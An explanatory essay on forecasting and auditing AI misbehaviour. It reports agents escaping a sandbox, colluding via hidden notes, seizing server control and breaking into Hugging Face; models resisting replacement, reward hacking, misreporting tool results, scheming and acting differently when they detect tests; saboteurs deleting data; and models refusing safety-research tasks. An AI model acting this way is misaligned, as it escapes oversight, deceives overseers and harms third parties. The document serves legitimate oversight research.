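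The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It questioned each model at length, then submitted ten guesses, and succeeded if any of them described the hidden behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated this 16 times for each model and each set of tools. The table gives the overall success rates for some of them.

| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
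| Conversation and transcripts from Petri | 30.9% |
| Conversation and unusual prompt formats, one prompt at a time | 34.5–35.0% |
| Conversation and unusual prompt formats, in varied batches written by a helper model | 51.6–58.0% |
| Conversation and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools only widened the range of inputs. The same unusual formats didn't help when the investigator had to think of each prompt itself, so it seems to have lacked variety in its prompts.

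Tools that read or alter activations did worse than the best of these. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, but made almost no difference on models trained on conversations. Sparse autoencoders helped little on any type of model, in line with their record on unfamiliar inputs. Activation oracles and one kind of steering were the most useful, and each beat plain conversation on eight of the 14 behaviours.

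Some tools produced good evidence when Sheshadri and colleagues tested them alone, but the investigator used them too seldom, failed to tell the evidence from noise, or could not turn it into a hypothesis. They call this the tool-to-agent gap. A more capable investigator might get more out of the same internal evidence, so the result doesn't settle how much information the activations contain.

The tools' success depended heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. The best tool succeeded in more than 80% of attempts on models trained on documents, but its advantage largely disappeared on models trained on conversations and then given the stronger training against confession. A model that has read descriptions of its own behaviour can presumably repeat them. When real misbehaviour emerges from rewards, the model has not read any such descriptions, so the overall success rates may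 be too optimistic.

An overseer of a fine-tuned model may also have the version from before the fine-tuning. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* proposes comparing the two, either by isolating the largest pattern in the changed parameters or by generating text on which their predictions differ most. This narrows the search to what the fine-tuning changed, so it would miss anything already present in the earlier version.

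All 56 models in AuditBench had hidden behaviors, so the benchmark can't measure how often an investigator would wrongly flag a harmless model. Anthropic's *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026) describes a blind test in which a human auditor, working with an automated one, had to tell three saboteurs from two harmless models. The saboteurs deleted data or broke code when Anthropic's own staff used them, but generally not in other settings. The paper concludes that an audit can catch this kind of saboteur, but Anthropic had not trained the saboteurs to conceal what they were doing.

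### Forecasting the worst of 100,000 queries

An audit of a few hundred conversations will usually miss a behaviour that one query in 100,000 brings out. Jones and colleagues forecast such rare behaviour by measuring how likely each query is to produce it. A query that never produces the behaviour in a small test may still have a one in 10,000 chance of doing so, and they call this chance the query's elicitation probability, *p*.

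Let Q(*n*) be the value of *p* that only one query in *n* exceeds, so that Q(100) marks the start of the top 1%. A test with 1,000 queries gives Q(100) and Q(1,000) directly, and the task is to extrapolate to Q(100,000). Jones and colleagues first convert each probability into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*), which rises with *p*. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used for events such as record floods, suggests that the share S of queries scoring above ψ follows a simple rule at the top of the range:

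ln S(ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*

Here *a* is negative, because fewer queries reach higher scores. They fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting S to 1/*n* and solving for the score gives

ψ(*n*) = −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*, and then Q(*n*) = exp(−exp(−ψ(*n*)))

Suppose that the top 1% of the test queries starts at *p* = 10⁻⁸ and the top 0.1% at 10⁻⁴. The line through these two points has *a* ≈ −3.32 and *b* ≈ −14.3. Every tenfold increase in *n* then halves the exponent, so the forecast is 10⁻² for the top query in 10,000 and 10⁻¹ for the top query in 100,000. The most dangerous query in the test worked about once in 10,000 attempts, yet 100,000 queries after release will probably include one that works about one time in ten. The forecast is sensitive to noise, though. If the second probability had been measured as 10⁻⁵, the forecast for 100,000 queries would have been about 1% instead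 of 10%.

About 72% of the forecasts were within one power of ten of the truth, so for the average error to be 1.7 powers of ten, as given earlier, the others must have been off by at least 3.5 on average. Jones and colleagues did better at forecasting how many queries would pass a given level of danger when none had passed it in the test. Their error was about 0.8 powers of ten, compared with 3.3 to 4.0 for the simpler statistical baseline.

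They also applied the method to a model's own conduct. They wrote 100,000 sets of instructions that gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different jobs and personalities, then asked it multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. In the cases that matter most, where no instructions in the test had made the bad choice more likely than not, the error was 0.14, compared with 0.18 for the baseline, a much smaller advantage. The model may also act differently with real tools than it does when choosing between two written options.

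Many queries that are each unlikely to produce a harmful answer can together be as dangerous as a single query that is likely to produce one. If each of 500,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of getting at least one harmful answer is over 99%.

The method forecasts how bad the worst query will be without identifying it, but it can still help direct a search. In one experiment, Jones and colleagues used forecasts to choose between a cheaper model that could write many test queries and a better one that could write fewer. They picked the more productive option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that was better more often. When one option was more than 100 times better, they were right 79% of the time.

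### Deducing a probability without sampling

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation, wants to estimate the probability of rare behaviour from a network's internal workings. Suppose a model misbehaves only when 20 independent conditions all hold, and each holds on half of its inputs. Testing random inputs would take about a million tries to find one case of misbehaviour. A tester who knew the 20 conditions could instead use a few hundred inputs to estimate how often each one holds, then multiply those frequencies to get about 2⁻²⁰, or one in a million.

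Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the conditions are independent. If all 20 conditions have the same cause, the model misbehaves on half of its inputs. An estimate of this kind therefore requires explaining how the parts of the network affect one another.

ARC's published work on this started with a very simple case. As Jones and colleagues describe it, Wu and Hilton (2024) estimated the probability that a model would produce one particular token on prompts from an artificial source. An overseer instead asks about whole patterns of behaviour, such as whether an agent will deceive its user.

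*Returning to ARC* (2026), by the organisation's returning executive director, describes how far researchers are from being able to explain the behaviour of neural networks. Mathematicians can explain how often a random number is prime, and physicists can explain why simulated billiard balls gather on one side of a table. But the only way to learn how often GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model from 2026, solves a given type of mathematics problem is to run it and count, because nobody can derive the rate from the network.

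ARC is betting that every such regularity has an explanation and that a computer can find the explanation about as easily as training produced the behaviour. ARC's director thinks the first claim is very likely true and gives the second less than a 50% chance. If both are true, an explanation of a model's good behaviour in training should also show when that behaviour will stop. For example, it could show that the model tells the truth only when it believes it is in training. The director gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its work obsolete. If the bet is going to fail, the director thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within six to twelve months.

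### What a hypothesis does to the search

Until something like this works, an overseer has to choose which situations to try, and a high-level description makes the choice much easier. For example, the hypothesis that a model protects its own continuation implies that the model will misbehave when somebody plans to replace it and it can prevent this. Suppose one ordinary task in 10,000 involves such a threat, and the model resists in one of every 20 such cases. By the 3/*n* rule, an overseer who samples ordinary tasks needs about 600,000 of them for a 95% chance of seeing the model resist. If the overseer tries only threats of this kind, about 60 are enough.

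The hypothesis might also be slightly wrong. *Returning to ARC* describes current AI systems as obsessively focused on their immediate task. A model like that would also resist replacement, but only because it had work to finish. Both descriptions lead to the same prediction in the situation everybody tests, but to different predictions in others.

| Situation | If it protects its own continuation | If it protects its current task |
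|---|---|---|
| Replacement halfway through a task | Resists | Resists |
| Replacement after the task is finished | Complies only if it sees no way to resist | Complies |
| Cancellation of the task, with no threat to the model | Complies | Resists |

An overseer who believed the model was motivated by self-preservation would never test the situation in the last row, where a model focused on its task would be dangerous. As with the rats and their food pellets, somebody has to think of both descriptions before searching for situations that distinguish them.

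AuditBench provides some evidence that a search based on a narrow idea of the danger can miss other problems. The standard Petri scenarios mostly give the target model a chance to commit high-stakes sabotage. When the investigator could read transcripts of these scenarios, it identified the models that defer too much to users in 41 of 64 attempts, up from 17 with conversation alone. But it identified the models with a hidden attitude to animal welfare in only 37 of 64 attempts, down from 60. It may have focused on the transcripts instead of asking about a wider range of subjects.

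An auditor that knows which behaviour to look for can also spoil the test. Anthropic advises researchers to tell the auditor which behaviour interests them, because it then probes more effectively, but warns that it may push the target towards that behaviour in an unrealistic way. In the whistleblowing tests, the auditor sometimes asked whether any authorities ought to know. A model that then contacted the authorities was following the auditor's suggestion, so the result was weak evidence of what it would do unprompted.

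Models are not yet good at suggesting dangerous situations that people have missed. Anthropic found that they were poor at inventing realistic scenarios from scratch but good at varying one that a person had written. An automated search can therefore cover variations on a person's scenario thoroughly without ever trying a different kind of scenario.

### What an unsuccessful search shows

The more likely a search is to detect a behaviour that exists, the stronger the evidence of its absence when the search finds nothing. Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour like those in AuditBench. If the search detects such behaviour with probability *d* and never raises a false alarm, an empty result multiplies the odds by 1 − *d*. The 10% falls to 6.7% if the search is ordinary conversation, which has a 35.5% success rate, and to 4.5% if it uses the best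 tool, which has a 58% success rate.

Repeating the search helps less than it would if the attempts were independent. Some behaviours are harder to find than others, and an investigator that overlooks a behaviour once will tend to overlook it again. Ten attempts that each succeed 35.5% of the time will therefore all fail more often than the about 1% expected if they were independent. Trying a different method is more useful than running the same one again.

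A search can also find nothing because the model never faced the choice. When Anthropic made Petri's scenarios more realistic, several models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. The transcripts suggested that some models had not noticed the opportunities to act, which now came later and among ordinary material. If a model scores better for that reason, the score is not evidence of better character.

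Refusals cause a similar problem. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory. They found no confirmed sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preliminary version of Opus 4.5 often refused to do the work, which leaves open what they would have done if they had accepted.

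Even a thorough search of one situation may reveal little about how a system would behave in similar ones. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of recent research, reports a finding that models schemed close to 0% of the time in realistic settings, but that changing one snippet of the prompt or one tool could raise the rate dramatically. An overseer who had tested only the original version would have badly underestimated how often the models schemed after such a change.

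Searches that optimise for bad behaviour are more powerful, but Jones and colleagues point out that they can turn up failures so rare that no user would encounter them, and can miss common ones by varying the wrong part of the input. A search that finds nothing is most informative when the same method has already found a planted behaviour of the same kind, under the same conditions, in a model that was concealing it.

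## What deployed systems have shown

Release is a harder test of a forecast than any planted behaviour, because users put the system into situations that no tester chose. Outsiders can rarely compare forecasts with behaviour after release, because this requires both the forecasts and the users' conversations. OpenAI has both and has published a detailed comparison.

### Forecasting a release from earlier conversations

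In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested a simple way to forecast how often a new model will misbehave. They took users' conversations with the previous model, removed identifying details and cut each one off after a user message. The new model wrote the next reply, and another model checked that reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The share of replies with each kind was the forecast. After the release, the same checker went through real conversations with the new model to test the forecast.

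The study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models in the GPT-5 series. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their final forecasts some weeks after the release but before they looked at the outcomes. The table gives some results per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed | Previous model (GPT-5.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing the results of tools | 198.2 | 206.8 | 65.0 |
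| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 25.0 |
| Hateful content | 25.1 | 39.0 | 17.9 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 10.6 | 32.1 | 12.6 |
| Stating as fact what its own reasoning treats as untrue | 127.2 | 322.3 | 267.7 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 1.7 | 35.2 | 11.0 |

The prediction in the first row is impressive, because the rate more than tripled between the two models and the simulation forecast almost exactly that increase. The simulation badly underestimated calculator hacking (last row), in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The model did this 21 times as often as forecast.

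The simplest alternative to the simulation is to assume that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. The simulation came closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average loss was no lower on the scoring rule the researchers had chosen in advance. The published rates imply that the median forecast and the median guess of no change were both off by a factor of about 1.5. Williams and colleagues also report that a mistyped figure had at first made the simulation look better than the simple guess, and correcting it reversed the comparison.

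The simulation did better where behaviour changed. In eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it was more accurate than assuming no change. The researchers also compared it with OpenAI's usual test, which uses real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Across several releases, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of 13 large changes, while the usual test got seven right. But nobody knows before a release which changes will be large. Over all 27 comparisons, including the small changes, the simulation got 20 right and the usual test got 16.

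To find the source of the errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 regenerate its responses in real past conversations. Most of the largest errors remained, so they came from differences between the simulated and real software around the model and had little to do with changes in what users asked. The researchers estimate that with a perfect copy of the real software, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's remark that only systems behave matters in practice here, because a forecaster who understood the network perfectly could still have missed the calculator hacking.

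The method runs the model in situations much like those it will soon encounter, without using any description of the model's goals or character. This makes it a strong baseline for any high-level description, except where no similar conversations exist. Williams and colleagues say their results do not show that the method would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do, such as new tools, and that, like other tests of limited size, it would probably miss very rare failures.

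Outside auditors can make similar forecasts with public data, though less accurately. The researchers repeated the forecasts with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, and the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. When used to pick the better behaved of two models, these forecasts were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

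### When a model can tell that it is in a test

A forecast based on tests assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the cases it believes are real and in none of the cases it believes are tests. If it recognises 99% of tests, 10,000 tests will produce about one failure. If it mistakes 5% of real uses for tests, 10,000 real uses will produce about 95 failures. Running more tests of the same kind would only give a more precise estimate of the lower rate.

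Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. In every group of conventional tests, the model labelled at least 98.9% of the records as tests. It gave the same label to 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. In its reasoning, the model mostly cited obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. The real conversations it mistook for tests came largely from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with school assignments.

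A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it otherwise, so the researchers also searched the reasoning that the model writes before it answers. GPT-5.2 wrote that it was in a test of its alignment (whether it pursues the intended goals) in 26.8% of runs designed to reveal scheming and in 0.018% of real conversations. It reasoned about how someone was overseeing or scoring it, which the researchers call metagaming, in 62% of the scheming tests and 0.12% of real conversations. These counts would miss cases where a model recognised a test but didn't write that it had.

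Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) report in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests on current models. The experiment in which Claude misbehaved after researchers removed the concepts "fake" and "fictional" also suggests that this awareness can make a model behave better in tests. But it could also make a model behave worse, since a model that thinks a scenario is a game may do things it would never do to real people. A developer therefore can't correct for awareness by multiplying the measured rate of misbehavior by a fixed number.

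Simulated conversations largely avoid the problem because real users wrote the prompts. Agents are harder to simulate because an agent may call hundreds of tools, and the results depend on files and services that have since changed. For about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff, Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the tools' results. When a third model tried to pick the real session from a pair, it chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. After they gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code and other aids, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

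The UK AI Security Institute also tried to make its tests for sabotage of safety research realistic. None of the four models that Souly and colleagues tested could reliably tell records of work in the simulated laboratory from real ones. Yet when asked, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preliminary version of Opus 4.5 could tell the test scenarios from real deployment. Perhaps the setting was convincing but some of the events were implausible, such as threats to replace the model. When not asked, Opus 4.5 showed less awareness of being tested than Sonnet 4.5. It may have suspected less or voiced fewer of its suspicions. The tests found no confirmed sabotage, but this is good evidence about these models only if their suspicions, voiced or not, did not affect their behavior.

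### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents were working on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it uses for customers so that it could measure the agents' full ability. It ran the agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no direct internet access. Most of them used an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest used GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

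The sandbox depended on a prediction that the agents would not get out. OpenAI says it set the controls according to its understanding of the threat at the time. ExploitGym measures what a model can do, but OpenAI did not build a test of how readily a model attacks infrastructure until after the incident, so there was no predicted rate from such a test to compare with what happened.

Warning signs had appeared earlier, however. In May, an agent in training could not get a file it needed, so it left a note on a shared server asking other agents for it. Other agents began leaving notes too. In late June, agents took administrator control of the server. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, and staff traced the activity to ExploitGym but advised that the test did not need to stop. In early July, the agents' traffic brought the server down. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it had found and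 resumed the tests on 7 July. The next day, agents had a new way to leave notes and another to reach the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warning signs.

The fullest account of the agents' behaviour is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent three investigators to OpenAI for a total of six days. They found that about 1,200 agents that should have had no contact with one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack.

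When OpenAI closed one route and restarted the tests, it unintentionally ran something like the experiment with the rats and the spoiled pellets. If the agents had only learned a particular route, closing it should have stopped them. Instead they looked for another, as one would expect if they were pursuing a result. The evidence is ambiguous, because some of the agents had trained while the earlier notes were on the server, and leaving notes may have become a habit. Still, anyone who had summed up the June episode as "these agents will use whatever they can reach to pass" would have doubted that closing one route was enough.

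OpenAI also found two conditions that made the behaviour more likely. No model has solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and many of these may be impossible. They make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks agents discussed in their messages, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to join in. An overseer can use this if-then description to decide which runs to watch.

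OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario" that required impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents to coincide. None of these conditions was unusual on its own, though the combination may have been. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets are impossible to exploit as intended, developers want models to be persistent, and the messages had been appearing since May.

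### A motive found afterwards

Knowing that the agents were trying to pass would not have been enough to predict the attack. According to METR, they had worked out early on how to produce the required answers without doing the tasks. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that an automatic scorer would read the record of their work and reject improperly obtained answers. OpenAI ran no such check. An agent with the same goal that knew this could have submitted the answer and received full marks. METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

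Chalmers's thought log would have needed to include both the goal and the mistake. An overseer who recorded only the goal would have expected the agents to submit their answers and stop.

OpenAI's report instead emphasizes that the agents wanted to cheat by finding solutions online. Fortune (2026) had given much the same account in July. METR's own figures are consistent with both its account and OpenAI's. Its investigators had AI analysts label the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack at its busiest hour, allowing more than one reason per agent. The analysts labelled 97 agents as interested in the scorer, 89 as interested in solutions or records of other attempts, 66 as wanting credentials or shared infrastructure, and 21 as wanting to help other agents.

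METR did not have time to check these labels carefully. The AI analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models behind the attack, and METR found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading. Human investigators could not have read the records in six days, because there were about 1,300 and many were millions of tokens long.

OpenAI and METR both based their accounts on records they read after the attack. OpenAI could have made a vaguer forecast earlier, because it already knew that all leading models sometimes reward hack, meaning they earn a high score in a way the test's designers did not intend. The training history could have made that forecast more precise. When OpenAI reviewed the training runs that contributed to the research model, it found that cheating had increased, and that in one run attempts to probe the surrounding systems had increased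 too. Training had sometimes rewarded this behaviour, for example when an agent gave itself administrator rights to change the time shown on a post. According to the persona selection model, such rewards favour a character who ignores limits. A forecaster who had these figures in June could have made a good case for keeping the tests switched off, but OpenAI compiled them only afterwards, when it knew what to look for.

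The two accounts of the motive predict different behaviour, so an experiment could help decide between them. Researchers could tell agents truthfully, in a sealed environment, that the scorer checks only the final answer. If METR is right, most agents that already have the answer should submit it and leave other systems alone. If the agents want genuine solutions, they should keep searching. But OpenAI has deactivated the research model, and METR never had the chance to question it.

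OpenAI ran one experiment on what changes the behaviour, giving models the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. Their tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym fell, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. This suggests that the bare model in the July test was a poor guide to how the product behaves. But OpenAI calls related experiments preliminary, and they used the same test that had already gone wrong. If the rate started at 20%, a hundredfold reduction would still leave 2,000 attacks in a million runs.

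METR's investigation did not examine whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances, which is what an overseer would most like to know. According to The Decoder, METR wants inquiries into such incidents to address this question and establish whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour. It expects a full inquiry to take weeks or months.

### What a few incidents can establish

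The July incident proved that hundreds of agents can organise an attack on another company without any person instructing them to, which someone could reasonably have doubted before. It also refuted the prediction that the sandbox would hold.

It is much weaker evidence of how often such things happen. The 700 attackers read the same messages and nearly all ran on one model, so they are not independent cases. More than 90% of the agents already using the message board when the attack began soon joined the attack. Under the correction for clustered tests given earlier, a group of 700 with a correlation of 0.9 would count as roughly one independent case.

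People also learn only about the incidents that somebody notices. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI linked it to its own agents four days later, after an alarm about different activity. Agents had been leaving notes for one another since May, but the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood what this meant. An incident with no victim to report it might never have been discovered. More careful developers will find and publish more incidents, so the number of incidents a company discloses is a poor basis for comparing it with others.

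Other developers have had similar problems. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests. METR notes that agents from other companies have also set up improvised message boards. At both OpenAI and Anthropic, the harm happened during tests, before there was any question of how the models would treat customers. Anthropic's incidents make it less likely that the cause was specific to OpenAI, but they don't show that the two companies' agents had the same motive.

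In hindsight, people can also easily explain the attack by describing the agents as obsessed with their task or as loyal to their peers. If the agents had stayed in the sandbox, people could have explained that too, by saying they respected rules or lacked skill.

### Decisions that depend on these forecasts

OpenAI's staff let the test continue in June, and the company resumed its tests in July. Both decisions were in effect predictions that nothing worse would follow. OpenAI now uses models to monitor agents' reasoning and actions, and it expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. But its designers had already studied that incident, and the next one may look different.

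Tests can also stop a release. In September 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests. If the forecast behind such a decision was too pessimistic, nobody will find out, because the public never uses the model. Comparisons like the one for GPT-5.4 therefore cover only models whose test results looked good enough for release, so they hardly ever reveal false alarms, though they can reveal false reassurance.

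That month, OpenAI also called for safety cases before frontier training runs continue. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. One for the ExploitGym agents could have rested on the claims that they could not leave the sandbox and that they would not try. By the end of June, OpenAI's own logs contradicted the second claim, so the case would have depended entirely on the sandbox being able to contain the agents.
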